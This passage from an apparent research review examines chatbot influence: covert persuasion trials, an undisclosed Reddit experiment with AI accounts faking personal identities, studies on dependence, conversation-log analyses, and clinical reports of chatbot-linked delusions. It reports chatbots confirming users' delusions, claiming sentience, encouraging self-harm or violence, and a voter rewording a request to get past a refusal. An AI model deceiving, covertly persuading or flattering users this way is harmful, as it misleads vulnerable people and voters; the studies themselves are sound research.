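People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and slightly more intent on persuading them than the control group did. Their willingness to recommend it to a friend and their willingness to keep using it were each 0.11 SD lower. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this could lose customers.

That is possible, but there is little evidence for it. These shifts were about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and most people probably noticed nothing. Trust in the chatbot did not fall, and the covert group sent about as many messages as the others, though everyone was paid to use the service. A better argument is that to get a larger effect, a company would have to make the chatbot raise politics more often or argue at greater length. That would make it more like the open conversation, which people easily recognised as persuasion.

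### What a company could do differently

The trial probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. The researchers chose an issue on which opinions move easily, paid people to keep talking and added features that steered them towards economics. The effect might be smaller in an election between well-known candidates.

Other features of the study limited the chatbot's influence. The researchers changed only the system prompt and kept its instructions deliberately restrained, whereas a company could also use post-training to make its model more persuasive or choose which sources the model's web searches favour. Participants had used the chatbot for only a few weeks, and they had read a consent form that mentioned possible exposure to persuasive information, which may have made them warier. A company could also promote a general political outlook across hundreds of topics, which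 would give it many more opportunities to influence users. Velez and colleagues reply that outside auditors would then have more chances to detect it.

The trial can't show whether the effect lasted, because the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey after seeing how small the effect was. It also provides little evidence about the effects of years of use. But it counts against the simplest version of the fear, that a company could quietly sway millions of voters by adding a paragraph to a system prompt.

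The effect measured after the open conversation may be a more realistic estimate than earlier ones. In a separate survey experiment on Prolific, one conversation about basic income shifted attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude, compared with 0.36 SD among the voters in the trial. The two groups differed in several ways, but the gap suggests that people who regularly take paid surveys may be easier to persuade than other voters.

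### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

An earlier test of covert persuasion seemed to find a much larger effect. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers did not disclose that an AI had written the comments. A poster who changes their mind can award the commenter a "delta". According to a draft of the results, the AI-written comments won deltas three to six times as often as comments by human users.

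Everyone who posts on the forum has asked for counterarguments, so exposure is guaranteed, and commenters can argue at length. Limited exposure and short arguments held back the chatbot in the eight-week trial, so the forum result is compatible with the tiny effect on views about basic income.

The study also gives only limited support to the headline comparison between AI and human commenters. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI comment, such as generic ones and ones tailored to traits that another model had guessed from the poster's history. These kinds can therefore be compared with each other, and tailoring seemed to add little. But the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human commenters, who choose where to comment and often write only a line or two. A delta is also a public gesture, and the researchers did not measure anyone's opinion privately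 or ask again later. Some of the AI accounts invented personal experiences, so their success may owe as much to false testimony as to good arguments.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and objected that nobody had agreed to take part. Their rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The accounts had posed as people including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, and the researchers had inferred users' age, gender and politics from their posts. The researchers answered that asking for consent would have ruined the test, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such accounts could be. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the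 team decided not to publish.

In the eight-week trial, Velez and colleagues told people in advance that they might encounter persuasive information, without naming the topic, and could still test covert persuasion. This seems to weaken the argument that consent would have made the forum research impossible. This kind of consent does have a drawback, because forewarned people may be harder to persuade than unsuspecting ones. But someone who opens a forum to discuss politics has had no chance to weigh that trade-off or to refuse to take part.

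### Memory, personal data and repeated use

A chatbot that someone uses for weeks can also build up information about them. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effect of this with 992 people, who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One version kept no information from one day to the next. Another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

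People could tell when the chatbot had information about them, but they felt closer to it each day whichever version they used. Memory and profiles also made no detectable difference to whether people regretted what they had shared, or to how many impossible suggestions they accepted in a final test.

There were some exceptions. On the first day, people were less inclined to follow the advice of both personalised versions. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon feels intrusive. But the version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so this can't explain its result. The researchers acknowledge that its different instructions may be responsible. Over the five days, the number of personal details in this group's messages also rose faster than in the control group's, although people did not describe their conversations as more intimate. These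 details may matter for later influence, because a chatbot could use them to tailor its arguments.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute the growing closeness to repeated exposure. That is a reasonable guess, but everyone had five conversations, on a different topic each day, so the topics or growing familiarity with the questionnaire could have contributed. People who used the version with memory or the one without personal information also became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. The study had no group that spent the week without a chatbot, so it is unclear whether the chatbots caused this. People who used the profile-based version showed no such decline, perhaps because a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine.

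### Loneliness and dependence over four weeks

If people feel closer to a chatbot every day, they might come to depend on it or see less of other people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that examined this. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of format (text or one of two voices) and topic (personal, practical or freely chosen).

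Neither the format nor the type of topic had a significant effect on the outcomes, which included loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot. People who chose to use ChatGPT more tended to be worse off at the end. The researchers did not assign anyone to use it heavily, and lonely people may have talked to it more, so this result does not show that heavy use caused harm, though news stories about the trial can make it sound that way.

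The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier than not using it, because all nine groups used it. Dropout adds to the uncertainty, since only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, according to OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Mitchell and colleagues describe such losses as a common problem in long trials, which ask people to keep to a schedule for weeks. Those who stayed may have been the ones who enjoyed the conversations or had more free time.

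Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) later analysed the same trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They found that daily conversations made people more inclined to discuss personal matters with an AI and less inclined to do so with a human, but only when the conversations became personal. The researchers also ran two shorter experiments in which people said whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and then got one or the other at random. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had asked for the AI. Yet even those who had wanted a human became more willing to choose an AI next time.

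This random assignment makes the short experiments good evidence that a conversation with an AI can change who people say they would turn to. The longer trials have found little sign that people then see less of their friends. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days with a chatbot designed for companionship. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported a greater impact on their relationships, but this perception was not randomly assigned, so the link may not be causal. The three-week trial of sycophantic advice likewise found no detectable withdrawal from other people. So far, weeks of use seem to affect how people feel about confiding in a chatbot more than how much time they spend with others.

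### Chatbots as a source of information before elections

In the eight-week trial, the chatbot's influence depended on an opening in the conversation, but before an election some people bring up politics themselves. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the British general election of July 2024. About 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all the voters surveyed, said they had used one to look into political issues or current affairs. Only 9% named chatbots when asked separately about their sources of political information in the previous four weeks.

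The researchers then randomly assigned 1,147 people to investigate political topics such as immigration and climate change using either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. Both groups came to believe true statements slightly more and false ones slightly less, by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The chatbot users finished a little sooner.

The result is reassuring about the chatbots of 2024, but it doesn't quite establish that they inform people as well as search does. In the researchers' statistical model, looking into a topic widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible. The interval extends well beyond that range in both directions, so the chatbots could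 have been somewhat better or somewhat worse than search.

In another experiment, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic made no detectable difference to what people learned. This seems to contradict the persuasion experiments, but the average may hide an effect. The persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so it may have made some people better informed and others worse informed.

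In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher studied a chatbot closer to an actual vote. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 Californians who faced ballot measures on the minimum wage, rent control and criminal penalties. While they took a quiz about one of the measures, half the participants could consult the state's official voter guide and half could question a chatbot that drew its answers from the same guide. On questions whose answers lay deep in the guide, the chatbot group got 89% right and the guide group 76%. The chatbot group was also about half as likely to be very sure of a wrong answer.

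A week later, when nobody could use either source during the quiz, the two groups scored the same. The chatbot seems to have helped people find answers more than remember them. About a third of the messages sent to it were quiz questions, copied and pasted.

The study found no clear effect on how people voted, but it could easily have missed one. Among those assigned to the rent control measure, for example, the chatbot group was 8.6 percentage points more likely to report a "yes" vote. That comparison included only 218 people, so the interval is wide, from about −5 to 22 points. An official guide contains arguments from both sides, so there was no particular reason to expect a shift in one direction.

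Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reported broader benefits from a larger trial, with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. It tested an AI guide based on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of elections. Compared with people who used their own preferred sources, those who used the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party, and chose candidates who matched their policy views more closely. However, when Ash and colleagues surveyed people after election day, those who had used the chatbot were no more likely to say they had voted. There was little room for an increase, since 93% of the comparison group said they had voted for president.

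## Conversation records and clinical case reports

Even in the eight-week trial, Velez and colleagues paid people to keep chatting. Chatbot companies have records of what people say when nobody is paying them. These records can show how often users discuss an election, ask for a moral judgment or tell a chatbot that someone is following them. Psychiatrists have records of patients who arrive in hospital with delusions and a long chat history.

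### How a company studies conversations its staff don't read

Anthropic, which makes Claude, studies conversations with Claude using a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance the user wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation in a sample. The tool then groups similar answers, and Claude describes each group. To protect privacy, Anthropic drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Researchers see only the descriptions and the share of conversations in each group.

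As Anthropic acknowledges, a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and such mistakes are hard to find because nobody can read the conversations. In spring 2026 the company let three outside research groups run their own studies with the tool. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories for Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

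Even perfectly classified records have no comparison group. Suppose a woman asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship, and sends it. Researchers can't tell from the record what she would have written alone or what a friend would have advised. They also can't tell whether she was glad a month later, unless she returned to the same conversation to say so.

### Conversations that could distort beliefs, values or actions

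In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user rather than judging whether it had.

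| Type of potential | What it means | What counts as severe | How often it was severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The conversation could leave the user with false beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value-judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to Claude | The user does this systematically | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves decisions or actions that depend on their values to Claude | The user does this for many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

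Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as technical tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Mild potential was much more common, appearing in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type.

The definitions of value-judgment and action distortion depend on how much of the decision the user leaves to the chatbot, so even good advice can count as distortion. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a visit to a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment options and could abuse that position but usually doesn't. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how many people were harmed.

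The researchers also found signs of actual distortion, of beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of actions in about 1 in 5,600. Some users seemed to adopt a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, and then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Others sent a message Claude had drafted and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably a lower bound, because few people return to a chatbot to report a regret. The rates are a lower bound only if the model flagged few false positives.

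The accuracy of the ratings is uncertain. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale this counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one. Because moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe, the model would have inflated the severe count by about half if it had wrongly rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe.

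*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) shows how common such errors can be. A Gemini model searched donated chat logs for messages in which users expressed violent thoughts and flagged 133, but two researchers read them all and confirmed only 82. Of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, they confirmed 69. The error rates in the Claude study may be different because it used a different model for a different task, but nobody can check Anthropic's figures in this way.

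### From a low rate to a large number

A rare event can still happen often on a widely used service. Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At their rate of 0.076%, severe potential for reality distortion would occur in

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day.

This assumes that people use the other chatbot as they use Claude. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any type, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health. A chatbot that people used more for personal matters would probably have a higher overall rate. Some users may also account for many of the 76,000 conversations, so the number of people involved may be smaller.

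In the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, the most common problem was sycophancy, such as Claude answering "CONFIRMED" when a user claimed that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them. Claude seldom invented facts. The users' claims usually grew more elaborate as the conversation went on. In conversations with potential for the other two types of distortion, users mostly asked Claude to judge someone's character or write the exact words to send, and then accepted its answers.

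Nobody had instructed Claude to promote a view, so these cases are very different from covert persuasion. Anthropic describes users as "voluntarily ceding" their judgment, which is fair for someone who asks for a script but less so for someone in a crisis. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Severe emotional attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and extreme deference to its authority in 1 in 3,900.

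Conversations with more of these features, which the researchers call amplifying factors, generally had more potential for distortion and more signs that it had happened. This is only a correlation. The same model rated both the factors and the distortion from the same text, so a dramatic conversation might have scored highly on both.

### User ratings and the trend over time

Sharma and colleagues classified over 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average where users seemed to have acted against their values, but still above average where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. People who believe something false usually don't know that it is false, so they have no reason to complain.

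This fits the experiments in which people preferred sycophantic replies, but it is weaker evidence because few users leave feedback and the researchers couldn't see how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

They also tested whether training on human preferences would encourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over a user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and selected those that a reward model scored highest. This did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. The reward model therefore did not favour such replies as strongly as the thumbs-up data might suggest, but it did not discourage them either.

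Moderate and severe potential became more common in the feedback data over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise began soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the new models can't fully explain it. A shift towards personal topics can't either, because the rates also rose within the highest-risk topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, leaving a larger share of feedback about personal matters. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't show that the rate rose among all conversations.

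### How often people talk about politics

Records of political conversations are direct evidence of exposure, the first step of persuasion. Published rates of political conversation differ by a factor of ten or more, mainly because they measure different things. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a 2026 analysis from the newsletter Free Systems, used public data in which each conversation is labeled with a main topic. The other figures come from Anthropic's own reports, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

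| Source | Period in 2026 | What counts | Share of US conversations with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Systems | April and May | Politics or public records as the main topic | About 0.5% |
| Anthropic | 21–27 September | Any mention of politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Anthropic | 21–27 September | Specifically about elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Anthropic | 21–27 September | Request for advice on whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
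| Anthropic | Election Day | Politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
| Anthropic | Election Day | Specifically about elections or voting | Over 5% |

The two figures of about half a percent match by coincidence. A question about how Congress works would count toward the Free Systems figure but not as a conversation about elections. The 5.75% also includes people who follow the news, research public policy for work or need help with government services. Many of them may never reveal a political opinion.

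Free Systems found that 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half produced an explanation. That 3% covers advice on any political matter, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.01%, which is a share of all conversations and covers only voting. Requests for voting advice make up about 2% of conversations about elections.

The records do allow one comparison, between the eight states in the Free Systems data that held primaries in May and the 22 that held theirs later. From April to May, the political share rose from about 0.4% to 0.5% in the eight states and barely changed in the 22. The primaries therefore seem to have led more people to ask about politics, but eight states is a small sample, and the data can't show whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

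These rates support Velez and colleagues' argument that chatbots get few natural opportunities for political persuasion. On their own service, only about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms. But a small share of conversations can still involve a large share of people. At a rate of 0.51%, someone who has ten conversations a week would average two or three a year about elections, and the Election Day figures show that these conversations cluster around the time people vote.

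Some of these conversations may also influence voters more than others. Anthropic reports that people were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, and in the election experiments, chatbots had larger effects on a little-known ballot measure than on the choice between Trump and Harris.

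### Emotional conversations

Emotional conversations also make up a small share of the total. Moore and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involve emotional support, personal advice or companionship. OpenAI's 2025 report on emotional use of ChatGPT, the companion to the four-week trial, included an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations. The analysis found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the strongest emotional cues. An average across all conversations can therefore hide a group of people whose use is mostly emotional.

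### Delusions in conversations with chatbots

A delusion is a fixed belief held despite strong evidence against it. Psychosis is a broader condition that can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Journalists and some clinicians use the term "AI psychosis" for cases linked to chatbots. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) treats it as a working idea that nobody has yet validated as a distinct condition.

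Individual cases show why the chatbot's role is hard to isolate. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with grandiose delusions and auditory hallucinations. Over three months, she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which told her that someone she liked returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had also gone a week without sleep and had a mild fever and periods of confusion, so her doctors investigated physical causes as well.

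*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. The title attributes the psychosis to a substance, but a chatbot that contradicts medical advice could still make such an illness more dangerous.

Moore and colleagues collected complete chat logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came from the Human Line Project, a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. The logs contained 391,562 messages, which the Gemini model labelled using 28 categories.

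The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romantic messages may keep users talking, or users who are already deeply involved may both talk longer and become romantic.

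The chatbot responded inconsistently when users expressed suicidal or violent thoughts. In response to 69 suicidal messages, it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. In response to 82 violent messages, it discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged the violent thoughts in a third. These samples are small, but even one reply that encourages self-harm or violent thoughts can be disastrous.

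The headline finding, that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, needs more caution. The researchers counted summaries of the user's words as sycophantic. These summaries made up 36% of messages, but they are also common in ordinary helpful conversation. The study included only logs from people who came to harm, so it can't show which of the 28 categories distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones.

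### How a chatbot might strengthen a delusion

Most proposed explanations involve both the user and the chatbot. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) suggest that a person's existing vulnerability and heavy use combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. Tong and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the chatbot's agreement strengthens the user's delusion, which the user then brings back to the chatbot.

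A mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) indicates that such a loop does not require poor reasoning. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbours are spying on him, which is odds of 1 to 9. A sycophantic chatbot mentions ten true facts that each multiply those odds by 1.5, and leaves out the facts on the other side. If he treats the facts as a fair selection, the odds become

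(1/9) × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.4,

or a probability of about 87%. The example is invented, but it illustrates one of the paper's findings, that making a sycophantic chatbot stick to facts reduces delusional spirals without eliminating them. Costello and colleagues similarly found that a chatbot told to be truthful could still promote conspiracy theories by selecting facts.

The model shows what could happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people seemed to discount a chatbot's slant, which would slow or stop such a loop. Someone who is becoming psychotic may be less able to discount the slant.

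*DelusionEval* (2026) measures how current chatbots reply to 677 conversation histories drawn from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. The chatbots still showed behaviours associated with these spirals. Every model receives the same histories, so differences between users can't explain differences in the models' replies. But the test can't show how those users would have reacted to a different reply.

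### What hospital records show

Case reports can't show how common the problem is, because doctors tend to publish striking cases. Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, searched psychiatric notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The newest systematic evidence comes from Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026.

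The search found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse. The true number could be much higher, since the search depended on clinicians asking about chatbots and writing down the answer. It also missed anyone who never sought care there.

Bergson and colleagues argue that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the two aren't comparable. Bergson's figure is the share of patients over more than three years whose clinicians blamed a chatbot in their notes, while OpenAI's includes people whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be 560,000 people, but a service that large would have many users with psychosis even if it never made anyone ill.

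The researchers classified the chatbot as an "amplifier" of existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases. In six, the AI had become the subject of the delusion, and in only three, the chatbot seemed to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person. The researchers based these judgments on medical notes rather than chat logs, and nobody has clinically validated the categories they used.

Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis. The share was 18% among 17 patients with psychotic disorders who had used AI harmlessly, and 29% among 28 patients whose delusions involved AI but whose notes did not mention chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues conclude that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. That is plausible, but the difference could also arise if people who are becoming psychotic turn to a chatbot because they can't sleep or nobody else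 will discuss their ideas, or if clinicians ask more questions when someone first becomes psychotic.

A first episode of psychosis often followed earlier mental illness. Of the 28 patients, 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. This fits the view that chatbots more often worsen an illness than cause one, although a worse episode is also a serious harm.

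Twenty-four of the 28 cases appear in notes written after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. But about 23 of the study's 40 months came after the release, and chatbot use and press coverage of "AI psychosis" both grew in that time. The researchers recommend studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs, which could show whether the delusions or the heavy chatbot use came first.

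## Surveys, interviews and the sociology of chatbot use

Surveys of the general public can show how many people in a country use chatbots, because they also reach people who never use one. Company records cannot show this because they count conversations, and neither can hospital records, which count patients. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half (49%) said they used chatbots, and 24% said they did so every day.

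### Who uses chatbots, and for what

| Purpose | Share of all adults | Share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | 51% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 24% | 48% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% | 40% |
| News | 13% | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
| Companionship | 4% | 8% |

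Among adults in paid work, 38% used chatbots for their job. The two columns are easy to mix up, and NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) gives the share of chatbot users who search for information with one as 42%, less than half the true figure.

Chatbot use falls with age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those aged 65 and over. Richer adults are more likely to use chatbots than poorer ones (66% compared with 41%), but Republicans and Democrats use them about equally. About one in five adults under 30 have turned to a chatbot for emotional support, compared with about one in ten of those aged 30 to 49. Earlier Pew research found that searching for information is also one of the main uses among American teenagers.

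Chatbot use in France seems similar to that in Britain. *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* (Badouard, 2026) cites a national survey in which searching for information was the main use of generative AI. About 16% of French voters used AI during the most recent municipal elections, according to a think-tank study mentioned in franceinfo's *Des partis aux électeurs, l’IA redessine déjà la campagne présidentielle de 2027* (2026). That is close to the 13% of British voters who had used a chatbot to look into politics or current affairs in 2024, but the two figures measure different things in different years.

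Pew's figures have weaknesses too. Of the panel members Pew invited, 87% took part, but the response rate is 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pew weights the answers to match the population on characteristics including age, education and internet use, but people who agree to take regular online surveys may still be more comfortable with new technology than people who don't.

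Pew also changed its question. In August 2024 it asked whether adults had ever used a chatbot, and 33% said they had. The 2026 survey asked whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up might have said yes only to the old question, so the real growth could be larger than 16 points.

### Why use does not show influence

Pew also found that 58% of users said chatbots made them better informed, while 10% said chatbots made them less informed. Asked about their relationships with other people, 72% saw no effect, and the rest were almost evenly split between help and harm.

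People are bad at judging how much they have been persuaded, though, as the trolley experiment showed, and they can feel they have learned a lot from false claims. The 58% who feel better informed may be right, but we can't tell from their answers.

Comparing the opinions of users and non-users doesn't show whether chatbots changed those opinions, because users are also younger and richer. Surveys are more useful for measuring exposure, since they show how many people a chatbot could reach and who those people are.

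### How voters consulted chatbots in 2026

*Who should I vote for?*, a New York Times article republished in the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes several voters who asked a chatbot about their whole ballot in the 2026 US midterm elections. Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot and asked Claude how to vote. Claude declined. She then asked it to find well-regarded progressive groups and help her vote strategically to keep a Republican out of the top two in the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman.

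A libertarian voter in Atlanta got past a similar refusal by telling ChatGPT to go by the candidates' voting records. Refusals also depend on the model. Mendès France (2026), in *Présidentielle 2027*, asked eleven models more than 5,000 times who would be the best candidate for France in 2027. Half the answers named someone, though not always the same person. Six models named someone more than 80% of the time, while the other five, including Claude and Gemini, refused or avoided the question. Mendès France demanded a name in the prompt, so the test shows what a determined voter can get from a chatbot rather than what most voters receive.

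Saving time was a large part of the appeal. Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in California, faced 61 candidates for governor. He told Claude what he valued, narrowed the field to two and finished his ballot in under half an hour. "That's the most informed voting that I have ever done," he said. A voter in Baltimore spent one hour, compared with 20 the time before.

These voters mostly supplied their own values and asked the chatbot which candidates matched them, so it had less opportunity to change what they wanted than what they believed about the candidates. The result also depends on which facts the chatbot can find. Velez, who led the eight-week trial, told the Times that chatbots probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists have noticed and have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet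 points.

In one case reported by NPR, Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. On immigration, it could list several positions Senator Shelley Moore Capito had taken, but it had found less about her challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson. It said it had not simply assumed Fetty Anderson held the usual Democratic positions. The answer was careful, but it still left Johnson knowing more about Capito than about her challenger.

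McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots also got facts about voting wrong. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, worries about a less visible failure. He told NPR that a chatbot may select points that reinforce a voter's existing leaning, so that the voter becomes more confident without learning much. The BallotBot experiment in California gives mixed support for this concern. The chatbot didn't help people remember more than the official guide did, but it made them less overconfident while they could consult it. Unlike BallotBot, ordinary chatbots draw on the whole internet, not just an official guide.

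None of these interviews can show that a chatbot changed a vote. Reporters look for people with a story to tell, people who were misled may not know it, and Taylor might have chosen Bass anyway. But these voters raised the topic themselves and wanted a recommendation, which gave the chatbot a chance to influence them that rarely arose in the eight-week trial. Company records suggest that such requests are rare.

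### Deciding what to trust

The voters in these articles had no common method for checking answers. The Baltimore voter opened some of the links. David Rand, the persuasion researcher, gave an AI tool an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidates matched his values. He then showed his choices to friends who knew local politics better. Johnson called ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser" but still talked his choices through with it. The Atlanta voter wasn't sure that everything it told him was correct.

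People also trust a chatbot with some things and not others. The Baltimore voter was happy to upload a blank ballot but said he would never tell an AI how he had voted. In Pew's survey, adults under 30 used chatbots the most, but they were also the most likely of any age group to expect AI to have a negative effect on society (48%). Among people who didn't use chatbots, 54% gave privacy concerns as a major reason and 45% gave doubts about accuracy.

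Experience may not teach voters whether to trust a chatbot. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to discount an unreliable chatbot only when someone told them the right answers. A voter who picks a judge on Claude's advice will probably never find out whether the judge was a good match.

Sociologists have also asked what happens when people use a tool they know from work in their private lives. Martineau, Berlinski and Rowe (2026), in *ChatGPT, a colonialist agent of lifeworlds*, analyse conversations with ChatGPT using ideas from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas used "lifeworld" for the shared understandings that people rely on in families, friendships and communities. He called it "colonised" when the logic of markets and administration takes it over. For example, a man who has a chatbot write his apology to his brother gets a better text in less time, but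 he skips the awkward effort that might have helped them understand each other.

In Pew's survey, only 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship, so Martineau and colleagues' claim that chatbots are turning from simple tools into indispensable companions may be true only of some people. The three-week trial of sycophantic advice found slightly lower satisfaction with social life but no withdrawal from other people. Transcripts can show what people bring to a chatbot, but not what happens afterwards between them and others, such as how a brother responds to an apology. An ethnographer who spent months with a family or a congregation could observe both.

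### Writing that becomes more alike

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, compared sets of texts by different people, since similarity can't be measured by looking at one writer at a time. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each person wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Participants were randomly assigned to write alone or with an assistant based on GPT-4o that suggested up to ten words at a time.

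The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 being a perfect match. Between Indian and American texts on the same topic, average similarity was 0.48 without the assistant and 0.54 with it. Texts also became more alike within each country. The assistant moved Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American writing, and American writing 0.12 standard deviations closer to unassisted Indian writing.

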